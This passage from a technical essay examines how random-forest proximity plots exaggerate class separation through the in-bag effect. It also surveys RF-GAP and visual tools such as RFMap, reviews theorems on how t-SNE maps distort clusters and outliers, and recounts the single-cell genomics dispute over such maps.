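$$p(i,j) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I\bigl(\ell_t(i) = \ell_t(j)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_t(i)$ is the leaf that point $i$ reaches in tree $t$, and $I$ is 1 if the two leaves are the same and 0 otherwise. The two dry, windy days from the walking forest reach the same leaf in the rain-and-wind tree and in the wind tree, but different leaves in the temperature tree. Their proximity is 2/3.

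Adele Cutler, who worked with Breiman on random forests, points out in the lecture slides *Random Forests* (2009) that proximity takes the importance of variables into account. Two points can differ greatly and still have a high proximity if the differences are in variables the trees hardly use. This makes proximity attractive to anyone who wants to see which inputs the forest treats as alike.

To draw a plot, the analyst converts each proximity into a dissimilarity, usually $1-p$ or $\sqrt{1-p}$, and applies multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS places the points on a plane so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. Unlike t-SNE, it is designed to reproduce large distances as well as small ones. *RFX* (2025), which describes a random-forest library, still uses Breiman's definition of proximity and recommends two- or three-dimensional plots to reveal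 the structure of the data.

### How the labels get into the distances

Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample of $N$ random draws, with replacement, from the $N$ training points. The chance that all the draws miss a given point is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e \approx 0.368$ as $N$ grows. A point is therefore in the sample, or "in-bag", with a probability of about 0.632, and is otherwise "out-of-bag" for that tree. Two given points are both in-bag for about 40% of the trees (0.632² ≈ 0.40).

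If the trees grow to purity, two points with different labels cannot share a leaf in any tree for which both are in-bag, unless their features are identical. Their proximity can therefore reach only about 0.60, while points with the same label have no such limit. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) conclude in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* that Breiman's definition exaggerates class separation.

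This happens even if the labels have nothing to do with the features. Suppose that somebody labels every training point by tossing a fair coin. If at least one of two points is out-of-bag for a tree, that point's label played no part in building the tree. Whether the two share a leaf therefore cannot depend on whether their labels match. Let $r$ be the average chance that they share a leaf in such a tree. If both are in-bag, they never share a leaf when their labels differ, and do so with some chance $s$ when their labels match. The expected proximities are

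$$\text{different labels: } 0.60\,r \qquad\qquad \text{same label: } 0.60\,r + 0.40\,s$$

so points with the same label come out closer on average, although there is nothing for the forest to learn.

The effect is largest for near neighbours. Take two patients whose measurements are so similar that a tree separates them only if it has to, which is when both are in-bag and their labels differ:

| Status of the two patients | Share of trees | Same leaf if labels match | Same leaf if labels differ |
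|---|---|---|---|
| Both in-bag | 0.400 | yes | no |
| One in-bag | 0.465 | yes | yes |
| Neither in-bag | 0.135 | yes | yes |
| **Proximity** | | **1.00** | **0.60** |

With the dissimilarity $\sqrt{1-p}$, the distance between the patients is 0 if the coin gives them the same label and 0.63 if it gives them different labels. The largest possible distance is 1.

Cutler's slides include the stronger claim that two cases from different classes must have a proximity of zero if the trees are deep. This is false for trees trained on bootstrap samples, as the 0.60 in the table shows. It is true when every tree trains on the full data set, as is usual in a variant called extremely randomised trees. In such a forest, the proximity between classes is zero whatever the labels are.

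A forest's accuracy on its own training data is misleading for much the same reason. About 63% of the trees have trained on any given point and vote for its label, which is already a majority. With coin-toss labels, the forest therefore makes almost no errors on its training data but does no better than chance on new data. Few analysts would accept training accuracy as evidence that a classifier works, but they may not recognise that a proximity plot of the training points is the same kind of evidence.

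The argument does not show how clearly the classes separate on the plane. Random labels produce small leaves, so $s$ may be low for most pairs, and MDS may use its two dimensions for other differences. An analyst can check this by shuffling the labels, retraining the forest and redrawing the plot. The effect also weakens if the trees stop growing before their leaves are pure.

### Separation in real data

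Rhodes and colleagues trained a random forest on Sonar, a data set of 208 sonar echoes in two classes. When only the trees that had not trained on an echo voted on it, the forest misclassified 33 echoes, an out-of-bag error of 15.87%. Yet on an MDS plot based on Breiman's proximities, a straight line would have separated the two classes almost perfectly.

The proximities themselves also exaggerate class separation, before anyone plots them. Rhodes and colleagues predicted each point's class by a vote of the training points, weighted by their proximity to it. If the proximities reflected what the forest had learned, this vote would be wrong about as often as the forest. They compared the two error rates on 19 data sets, training on 80% of each and testing on the rest. The table gives four of their results for Breiman's definition of proximity. Its third column is the forest's error minus the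 gap they reported.

| Data set | Forest's out-of-bag error | Error of proximity vote on training points | Gap on training points | Gap on test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Valley | 43.6% | 8.9% | 34.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Heart Disease | 41.7% | 11.5% | 30.2 points | 11.5 points |
| Sonar | 16.9% | 2.4% | 14.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Breast Cancer | 3.0% | 2.3% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

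Hill Valley is the dataset closest to the coin-toss case. It has two classes, and the forest did little better than guessing, yet the proximities assigned over 90% of training points to the right class. The gap between the proximities' accuracy and the forest's is much smaller on the test points, as the derivation predicts, because a test point is never in-bag. On Breast Cancer, the forest was accurate, so the proximities could not overstate its accuracy by much.

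### Why the plots look alike

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) raise a different objection in the random forests chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They write that proximity plots "often look very similar, irrespective of the data, which casts doubt on their utility". The plots tend to be star-shaped, with one arm for each class.

The textbook counts a pair of points only in trees for which both are out-of-bag, so the in-bag effect does not explain the star. Neither point's label influenced those trees, and points of different classes can therefore share a leaf. Hastie and colleagues attribute the star to the way trees divide up the data. A tree stops splitting a region once it is pure, so neighbours deep inside a single-class region often share a leaf, while neighbours on either side of a boundary do so less often. When Hastie and colleagues matched six points on a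 plot with their positions in the original two-dimensional data, points from pure regions lay towards the tips of the arms and points near a boundary lay towards the centre.

They add that the arms become more pronounced as the forest classifies better. The plot therefore does reflect what the forest has learned, and it should not have one arm per class if the labels are assigned by coin toss. But an error rate measures performance more precisely, and the plot shows little about which features the forest uses or how it combines them. It is more useful for finding individual points near the centre, where the trees are likely to vote for different classes.

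Readers of a published plot may not know which definition of proximity it uses. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the widely used R package randomForest counts only out-of-bag pairs. They found no paper that used the package and mentioned this, and they suspect that some authors were unaware of it.

### Proximities from held-out points

Computing each proximity only from trees in which both points are out-of-bag removes the bias, but leaves only about 13.5% of the trees for each pair, or about 68 in a forest of 500. These proximities also do not reproduce the forest's predictions well. In Cutler's 2009 results for the Sonar data, the forest's error was 13.9%, while the error of a vote weighted by these proximities was 21.6%.

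Cutler's slides also contain an early version of the solution that Rhodes and colleagues later developed as RF-GAP (Random Forest-Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving proximities). To find the proximities of point $i$, the method uses only the trees for which $i$ is out-of-bag. In each of these, it divides a weight of 1 equally among the in-bag points in $i$'s leaf, and then averages over the trees:

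$$p_{\text{GAP}}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{c_j(t)\, I\bigl(\ell_t(i) = \ell_t(j)\bigr)}{M_i(t)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of trees for which $i$ is out-of-bag, $c_j(t)$ is the number of times $j$ appears in the bootstrap sample of tree $t$, and $M_i(t)$ is the number of in-bag points in $i$'s leaf, counting repeats.

Suppose a point is out-of-bag for three trees. Its leaf contains two in-bag points of class A in the first tree, one of class B in the second, and four of class A in the third. Under RF-GAP, each tree divides a weight of 1/3 equally among the in-bag points in that leaf, so class A receives 2/3 and class B receives 1/3. The forest's out-of-bag vote is also two to one for class A. Rhodes and colleagues proved that a vote weighted by RF-GAP always gives exactly the forest's out-of-bag prediction. The point's label cannot affect its proximities to other points,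 because they are calculated only from trees that did not train on it.

In the experiments, the RF-GAP vote matched the forest's error almost exactly on both training and test data. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to random tie-breaking. The largest difference was on the test points of the Car data set, where RF-GAP was off by 2.3 percentage points and Breiman's definition by only 0.3. The RF-GAP plot of the Sonar data showed the forest's errors, since most misclassified echoes lay between the two groups or inside the wrong one. A plot based on out-of-bag pairs also showed the errors, but it placed some correctly classified echoes deep inside the wrong group.

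The proof applies to the table of proximities, not to the plot. RF-GAP is asymmetric, because $i$ must be out-of-bag and $j$ in-bag, whereas a plot needs one distance for each pair. Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, note that averaging the two directions solves this while keeping much of the benefit. Each point's weights also add up to 1, so with 208 echoes they average only 1/207, or about 0.005. With the dissimilarity $\sqrt{1-p}$, most pairs are therefore almost exactly 1 apart. A plane cannot hold so many equidistant points, so MDS must distort many of these distances.

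Another solution is to judge a plot only by points that no tree trained on. Aumon and colleagues mapped 70,000 clothing images using coordinates that record which leaves each image reaches. Their weighting ignores in-bag status, so the 60,000 training images may look too well separated. However, they scored each map by classifying the other 10,000 images by the nearest training images on the map. The forest-based maps separated the classes better than maps based on the raw pixels, and the in-bag effect cannot explain that improvement, because the forest was not trained on the test images' labels.

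### Which displays are exposed?

Several interactive systems for examining random forests include projections, but the dots represent different things in different systems. *iForest*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, places a t-SNE map of data items beside a table of correct and incorrect predictions. In their talk slides, they do not name the distance used for the map. If it compares only feature values, the labels cannot affect the positions, but if it uses Breiman's proximities, the in-bag effect can influence where the training items appear.

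Another iForest view shows the decision paths for one selected item, along with the ratio of positive to negative paths. The problem arises here whichever distance is used. If the item comes from the training data and the trees are pure, about 63% of the paths must predict its label. With coin-toss labels, half of the remaining paths would also predict it, for a total of about 82%. A ratio of more than four to one could therefore appear even if the forest has learned nothing general about the item.

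The Random Forest Similarity Map (RFMap) is clearly vulnerable to separation by construction. In *Random Forest Similarity Maps*, Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich (2021) describe a view that plots data instances by applying MDS to Breiman's proximities. In their example, an imaginary data scientist examines a forest of ten trees, with no depth limit, that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. The data cover 569 patients, 70% of them used for training. She sees two clearly separated clusters and takes this as confirmation that the model performs well. One selection in the example contains 360 patients, about twice as many as the test set, so the view must include training data.

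Karen's conclusion is correct, as the forest's 98.8% accuracy on the test cases shows. The separation of the training cases does not show this, because they would tend to separate even in a much worse forest. Mazumdar and colleagues warn users about projection error by making dots more transparent as their distances on the plane depart further from the dissimilarities. This cannot reveal the in-bag effect, because the effect is already present in the dissimilarities and even a perfectly faithful plot would reproduce it.

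Karen also studies patient 136, who had a malignant tumour that the forest classified as benign and whose dot lies among the benign cases. How to interpret that position depends on whether the patient was in the training set. If so, the malignant label would have separated the patient from any benign case in every tree trained on both. The label would not separate a test patient with the same measurements in this way, and that patient could lie closer to the benign cases for that reason alone.

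RFMap's other projection shows rules and, unlike the rule distance, places two of them close together if they apply to many of the same instances. The in-bag effect can also occur here. In pure trees, a training case can satisfy both a benign rule from one tree and a malignant rule from another only if it was out-of-bag for at least one of those trees. Rules for different classes therefore share fewer training cases than they otherwise would. This may contribute to what Mazumdar and colleagues call "strong knowledge clusters", groups of rules that predict the same class and apply to many cases. Calculating the overlap from test cases only would avoid the problem.

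*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* avoids this problem because each dot in its plot is a whole tree. A tree has no class label of its own, so there are no classes of dots to separate. The system measures the distance between two trees by matching each rule in one to the most similar rule in the other that predicts the same class, then averaging the distances between the matched rules.

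Its clusters of trees may also reflect how the researchers chose their distance and clustering method. They tried other distances, including one based on how often two trees make the same predictions, and rejected them partly because they did not produce strongly separated clusters. Clustering methods that look for dense groups also found no meaningful ones. The researchers blamed the form of the data, but the trees may not fall into distinct groups. The hierarchical method they chose assigns every tree to a cluster and can return several clusters even when the trees differ only by degree.

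## Data sets on which t-SNE shows false clusters or hides real ones

A proximity plot of training points exaggerates class separation because the labels influenced its distances. t-SNE can exaggerate separation even when the distances are sound. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map does not show how strongly the original data are clustered or how extreme their outliers are. Other researchers have proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are far enough apart, and have found real data sets whose clusters it fails to show. Most of this work concerns points in space, but much of it also applies to a table of rule distances.

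### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose that every squared distance in a table grows by the same amount $C$. The numerator of the input affinity becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The numerator of $p_{j|i}$ and every term in its denominator gain the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so $p_{j|i}$ is unchanged for any width $\sigma_i$. The entropy at each width therefore stays the same, and the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same $\sigma_i$. Once it has its starting positions, t-SNE uses the data only through the affinities, so every layout has the same loss as before, and the same starting positions lead to the same map.

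For example, take an item with two others at squared distances of 1 and 9, and let $2\sigma_i^2 = 4$. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives:

| | Squared distances | Ratio of distances | Numerators | Affinities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 9 | 3 | 0.78 and 0.11 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| After | 101 and 109 | 1.04 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.88 and 0.12 |

One item was three times as far away as the other and is now only 4% farther, but the affinities are the same because they depend only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 8 in both rows.

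For any set of points, we can build a second set with the enlarged distances by giving each point a new dimension of its own, in which that point has the coordinate $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all the others have 0. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new dimensions, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

Random noise has a similar effect. If thousands of features each contain a little independent noise, the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. That amount does not affect the t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all the distances became nearly equal, but the map hardly changed. t-SNE can therefore uncover real groups that noise hides in the raw distances, but the map does not show whether the groups were three times as far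 apart as their members or only 4% farther.

### An impostor with the same map

Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the map unchanged, because every $\sigma_i$ changes by the same factor. Bergam and colleagues combined the two operations to turn any data set into what they call an impostor. They scale the squared distances so that the largest is a small number such as 0.01, then add 1 to each. With 0.01, all the squared distances lie between 1 and 1.01, yet t-SNE can still produce the same layouts as before.

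Their Theorem 3 states this in terms of the silhouette score. It applies to any data set and any division of it into two or more clusters, each with at least two members, for which the score is well defined. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another data set of the same size whose score is that fraction of the original. At every perplexity, the two data sets have exactly the same stationary layouts, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent can stop. A score could thus fall from 0.6 to 0.006 without changing the possible maps. In the most extreme case, a map of two equal groups with a perfect score of 1 minimizes the t-SNE loss for data sets with any score between 0 and 1.

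The researchers built an impostor of a well-known genomics data set of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The real data and the impostor were hard to tell apart on the two t-SNE maps, although a plot of the distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

An impostor keeps the order of the distances, so a cell's nearest neighbour stays the same and the members of a group are still slightly closer to one another than to outsiders. The theorem therefore concerns the strength of clusters. It does not show that t-SNE can create clusters from nothing, because any fraction of an original score of zero is also zero.

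Many analysts reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. The invariance is then no longer exact, because PCA discards some of the dimensions that hold the added distance. Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data sets with very different silhouette scores, using 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A rule map computed directly from a table of distances has no PCA step, so the invariance is exact.

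### Nearly equidistant items

In a regular simplex, all points are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Every impostor is close to a simplex, so impostors made from different data sets are close to each other. Theorem 5 applies this idea to any two maps that t-SNE could produce for $n$ points at a given perplexity, such as one with two tight clusters and one with a shapeless blob. For any tolerance, however small, there are two data sets whose squared distances agree within that tolerance for every pair of points, but the first map is a stationary layout for one data set and the second map is a stationary layout for the other.

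To demonstrate this, the researchers deliberately chose tiny changes to the distances in a simplex of 200 points, with a tolerance of 0.01, and got very different maps. The theorem guarantees that some tiny changes have large effects, but not that random ones would produce convincing clusters.

A forest's rules as a whole are not close to a simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. In the vessel forest, a rule's conditions are described by eighteen numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each of nine features. Some pairs of rules may be only 0.005 apart and others 0.85 or more. The problem can still affect individual rules, because an item's affinities depend only on the differences among its squared distances to the other items.

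Suppose a rule has no near-duplicates and its two closest neighbours are at distances of 0.90 and 0.95, so the squared distances are 0.81 and 0.9025. Subtracting 0.80 from all of the rule's squared distances leaves its affinities unchanged, but these two become 0.01 and 0.1025, which correspond to distances of 0.10 and 0.32. t-SNE therefore treats a neighbour that is 6% farther away as if it were more than three times as far away.

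Isolated rules are likely to be more common after an analyst removes or merges similar rules, because that removes their near-duplicates. Small choices in the distance formula, such as whether to take the logarithm of a skewed feature, could then decide which group an isolated rule joins.

### One point that hides two clusters

A single point can also affect the whole map. For Theorem 7, Bergam and colleagues constructed two data sets with the same even number of points, four or more. In one, all the points are 1 apart, so the silhouette score is 0 for every grouping. In the other, the points form two equal groups. Points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart, which gives a score of about 0.42. They then added one point at the centre of each set. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE has the same stationary layouts for the two enlarged data sets.

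This happens because the centre is less than 1 away from every point in both sets. With $n$ original points, its squared distance from each of them is $1/2 - 1/(2n)$ in the equidistant set and $1 - 1/(2n)$ in the clustered set. The centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of every original point. At a perplexity of 1, each original point's affinity is entirely to the centre, so the affinities no longer contain any information about the groups.

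A perplexity of 1 is unusual, but the experiments show similar damage at typical settings. The researchers sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clusters, but the separation disappeared when the researchers added a single point at the mean of the data. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. A PCA plot hardly changed, and UMAP was less affected by a single point, although several could alter the shape of its clusters.

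The large number of dimensions makes this possible. In 2,000 dimensions, two random points from the same standard Gaussian cluster are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 units from the centre. Unless the two clusters are very far apart, a point in the middle is closer to every other point than those points are to one another.

Added points also weakened the clusters in a t-SNE map of real text, although the researchers had to design those points. They used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 1,024 numbers. To link articles on different topics, they made each new point by averaging the lists for ten random articles, then averaging the result with the centre of one of two broad clusters. Adding 220 such points, about a tenth of the data, roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the map.

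A list of rules can contain a central item that nobody put there deliberately. Take three invented rules whose features run from 0 to 1: "speed at most 0.2", "port distance at most 0.1" and "track curvature at most 0.9". The speed and port rules are 0.85 apart, but the curvature rule, which excludes little, is only 0.45 from the speed rule and 0.50 from the port rule. A very general rule may therefore be the nearest neighbour of many specific rules that have little in common. Removing subsumed rules makes this more likely, since it deletes specific rules and keeps general ones. The effect on a real rule map is uncertain, because if most rules have near-duplicates, t-SNE will assign most of their affinity to those duplicates and the general rule will have little influence on the map.

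### Outliers that disappear

t-SNE cannot show how unusual an item is. Theorem 9 measures this by the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if their diameter is smaller than that). Bergam and colleagues proved that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 on any stationary t-SNE map with many points, whatever the perplexity and however distant the outlier is in the data.

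The limit comes from a mismatch between input and output affinities. Each item's affinities to the others sum to 1, however far away they are. After the averaging and the division by $n$, an outlier's input affinities still sum to at least $1/(2n)$. On the map, a dot's output affinities shrink towards zero as it moves away from the others. If it moves too far, its input affinities exceed its output affinities, and the attraction pulls it back.

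In practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, far below the theorem's limit. When the researchers added about 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, t-SNE absorbed them without worsening the original articles' score.

The clearest example from ordinary data comes from Bergam and colleagues, who mapped financial records of 5,000 normal cases and 50 frauds. Each fraud was an outlier relative to the normal cases in the original 30 dimensions. A PCA plot kept most of the frauds separate, but t-SNE mixed them with the normal cases. In other tests, UMAP also hid outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often left them at the edge.

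The researchers had to add or move points to produce the impostor, the simplex and the two hidden clusters, but not to produce the fraud result. The fraud result also matters most directly for rule maps, because Andrienko and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to find implausible rules. An auditor may be looking for a rule that resembles no other, but a t-SNE map will place it near some group. The auditor would do better to sort the rules by each one's distance to its nearest neighbour.

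### Proofs that t-SNE recovers clusters

The results so far concern what a viewer can infer from a map about the data. Other theorems go in the opposite direction and show that certain clustered data must produce a clustered map. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase, in which the algorithm temporarily multiplies the input affinities. Their theorem has three conditions:

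- Any two items in the same cluster of $m$ items have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$. This is a tenth of what each pair would have if every item divided its affinity equally among the members of its cluster.
- The exaggeration factor and the step size of the gradient descent are in balance. The standard settings satisfy this for up to about 20,000 items.
- All the dots start very close to the origin.

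The dots of each cluster then contract exponentially fast towards a small ball. The ball's size depends on the total affinity between the cluster's points and points outside it. If this is high, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Two clusters could contract to the same place, but Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

Linderman and Steinerberger also conclude that, with suitable settings, if a t-SNE map of clustered data shows $k$ clusters, the data contain exactly $k$ clusters. This is compatible with the impostor theorem because they assume from the outset that the data are clustered, and they define clusters by affinities instead of distances. An impostor has exactly the same affinities as the original data, so it counts as equally well clustered under their definition. Their result may therefore give the right number of clusters without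 showing whether the gaps between them are wide or tiny.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, put their conditions on the distances themselves. They proved that t-SNE separates clusters drawn from a broad family of distributions, which includes bell-shaped ones, if the clusters are far enough apart. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, restate the conditions. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$, and there is a single number $\gamma$ for the whole data set of $N$ items, such that:

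- each member has more than half of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$;
- no two members of a cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$;
- members of different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1 + \gamma \log N)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.

No cluster can be much smaller than the average either. For 10,000 items and $\gamma = 1$, items in different clusters must be at least 3.2 times as far apart as the typical distance within a cluster, and items in the same cluster must be at least 0.71 times that distance apart.

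The ban on very close pairs is a problem for random forests, whose rules include many near-duplicates. Suppose a cluster of vessel rules has a typical distance of 0.2 but contains two rules only 0.005 apart. The ratio of these distances is 40, so $1 + \gamma$ must be at least 40² = 1,600. For 9,939 rules, other clusters would then have to be at least 24 away. With nine features, two rules can be at most 9 apart, because each feature contributes at most 1. These rules therefore cannot meet the conditions, and the theorem does not apply to their map, though t-SNE may still draw the clusters well.

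### Clusters that t-SNE missed

Yang and colleagues found five large data sets in which t-SNE hid clusters. For each, they made a table of the affinities between items, or a simpler table showing only which items were neighbours. When they sorted these tables by cluster, the high values formed clear blocks, which means that most neighbours belonged to the same cluster. They then ran t-SNE on the same tables for ten times the usual number of steps.

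| Data set | Items | Features | Appearance of the t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle records | 58,000 | 9 | diamond made of many small groups |
| Engine data | 126,701 | 22 | diamond made of many small groups |
| Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | diamond made of many small groups |
| Cell measurements | 1,000,000 | 17 | nearly a single ball |
| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | "hairball" |

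On the three smallest data sets, the researchers tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and output curves with lighter tails, but neither change helped. They also tried two other optimisation algorithms, which usually reached lower values of t-SNE's objective function but still did not reveal the main clusters. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, although its layouts scored worse on that objective. Better optimisation therefore could not correct the fault, which lay in the objective itself.

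One likely reason is that the neighbourhoods are small. At a perplexity of 30, each shuttle record has an effective neighbourhood of about 0.05% of the data, so the affinities mostly describe small local groups. Even at a perplexity of 150, the neighbourhood is less than 0.3% of the data.

The researchers also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the recovery proofs. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster had less affinity than Linderman and Steinerberger require. The handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as a real-life example also failed to meet the requirement. None of the seven data sets tested met the separation condition of Arora and colleagues for any value of $\gamma$ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

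The conditions are sufficient for a good map but not necessary, since t-SNE separates handwritten digits well even though they fail the conditions. Most real data also fail them, so an analyst can seldom rely on the proofs. The five cases in which t-SNE missed real clusters also matter for the vessel rules. Expert E4 thought the map of those rules was too complex to show a clear structure. That may have been true of the map, but the rules could still form clusters in the table of distances.

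### How many neighbours fit on a plane

Other methods of drawing a map face a similar obstacle. A general rule may have 20 specific rules as its neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. A faithful map would place all 20 within some distance $r$ of the general rule, but more than $r$ from one another. A plane has room for at most five rules placed this way, because any two of them must lie more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the general rule, and six such angles would add up to more than 360 degrees.

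Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied how many dimensions a layout needs to preserve neighbourhoods of any shape. They represent a data set as a graph in which a line joins each pair of neighbours. A layout preserves the graph if all neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart, where $\alpha$ may be less than 1 to allow some overlap. For nearly all graphs of $n$ items, the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to $\log n$. This is usually true even of graphs with pronounced clusters.

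The theorem is less restrictive for data sets of ordinary size than it may sound. For more than 82 items, the lower bound on the dimension is

$$\frac{\log n - 2 \log 2}{2 \log(8/\alpha)}$$

With 10,000 items and $\alpha = 1$, this comes to about 1.9. Snoeck and colleagues define dimension by how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one, which gives a plane dimension 3. The formula therefore rules out a plane only for more than about a million items. But the formula covers every conceivable kind of space, and ordinary space is much more restrictive. They cite an older result that nearly all graphs of $n \geq 37$ items need at least $n/15$ ordinary dimensions for a layout to show exactly which items are neighbours, which is 667 dimensions for 10,000 items.

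The phrase "nearly all graphs" refers mostly to graphs whose lines fall at random, and the neighbourhoods of rules are more regular. The vessel rules all come from 18 bounds, which limits how complicated their neighbourhoods can be. The proofs give good reason to expect wrong neighbours on a rule map, but an analyst can only find out how many by counting them.

### The dispute in single-cell genomics

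Biologists have argued about such errors in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and routinely show the results as t-SNE or UMAP maps. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, concluded that the distortions make these maps "counter-productive" for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the maps preserve useful information that Chari and Pachter had not measured.

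Chari and Pachter built Picasso, a method that trains a neural network to arrange cells in any shape the user chooses, such as an elephant, while keeping as much information about gene activity as it can. They scored plots by how well distances between and within cell types matched those in the gene data. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause and colleagues reproduced this result but added four other measures, on which the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot did much worse than t-SNE and UMAP.

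| Measure | What it compares | Used by | Result for t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance | each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map and in the data | Chari and Pachter | above 0.7 on average, where 1 means no neighbours in common |
| Rank correlation | the order in which other cell types are closest to a given type | Chari and Pachter | 0.4 or less |
| Max/min ratio | largest and smallest distance in groups of equidistant cells | Chari and Pachter | 4 to 200 times the ratio in the data |
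| Neighbour recall | share of 10 neighbours that are the same on the map and in the data | Lause and colleagues | above 15%, against below 5% for the elephant and PCA |
| Neighbour accuracy | whether neighbours on the map belong to the same cell type | Lause and colleagues | above 90%, against below 62% |
| Silhouette score | separation of cell types on the map | Lause and colleagues | more than 0.3 higher |
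| Adjusted mutual information | cell types and clusters found on the map | Lause and colleagues | more than 0.25 higher |

The two sides largely agree that the maps lose most of a cell's nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues found a recall below 40% for every method. If a cell keeps four of its ten neighbours, its original and new lists together contain 16 different cells, and the Jaccard distance is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, which fits Chari and Pachter's figures. The two sides disagree about whether this matters. If a cell's new neighbours are of the same type as the old ones, the map is still useful for finding cell types, but not for identifying which cells are most similar to each other.

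Chari and Pachter also found that the first 50 PCA dimensions, which aren't used for visualisation, preserved neighbours about as badly in many cases. This suggests that preserving exact neighbours is an unreliable test of a map when the gene data are noisy. Herring and Lister (2025) criticised this test directly in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*.

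Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores, meaning they were better separated, on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original gene data. They see this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues define exaggerated clusters by a large rise in the same score. The score rises in the same way whether the map is removing noise that pushed all the cells apart by a similar amount, which makes the clearer separation informative, or exaggerating slight differences between groups, which makes it misleading.

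Deciding between these explanations requires knowing the true groups. The published cell types do not quite provide this, because the original researchers found them by clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore also simulated cells with known types, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This is good evidence that the maps can recover real types, but it does not test how often they suggest types that do not exist. That test would require simulated cells with no distinct types.

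The measures that favour t-SNE most strongly assume that cells of the same type belong together, which is reasonable in biology. Rule maps have no equivalent of a cell type. The measures would have to use the predicted class instead, and rules that predict the same class need not have similar conditions, so a low neighbour accuracy would only confirm that the classes mix. The defence of t-SNE in genomics therefore gives limited support to its use on rules. Comparing a rule's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the table remains the more relevant test.

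Both sides of the disagreement advise against using distances on a map for further calculations. Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data, and so do de Bodt and colleagues in their review. Dmitry Kobak is an author of both papers, so the review is not neutral. The review includes examples of maps that revealed mislabelled samples, duplicates and unexpected clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. De Bodt and colleagues also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism than maps, although they too depend on subjective choices and force items into separate groups. They attribute this difference to the immediacy of pictures, which makes a false impression hard to dismiss.

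## A topic model of the same rules' conditions

Andrienko and colleagues included a topic model in RuleSense to find groups of conditions that recur across many rules, which would take a long time to find by filtering one feature at a time. A topic model needs no projection, so the distortions of a two-dimensional map cannot affect it. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply topic modelling to rules from a machine-learning model. Some of the topics match what one would expect of fishing vessels or epidemics, but others puzzled them. A topic can reflect how the forest classifies cases, but it can also result from how the rules were converted to text, the shape of decision trees or the factorisation.

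### Turning rules into documents

The thresholds in a forest's rules are numbers such as 5.145, and few recur exactly. If every threshold were a separate term, the vocabulary would be very large and few rules would share a term. RuleSense therefore divides each feature's range into a few intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of conditions. The vessel study used four intervals, or quartiles.

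Each condition then gets a code with one digit per interval. The digit is 1 if the condition overlaps that interval and 0 if it does not. The condition that minimum speed is at least 5.145 km/h overlaps the two upper intervals, so it becomes the term SpeedMinimum__0011. Log10Curvature__1000 stands for a nearly straight track. A rule is a short string of such terms.

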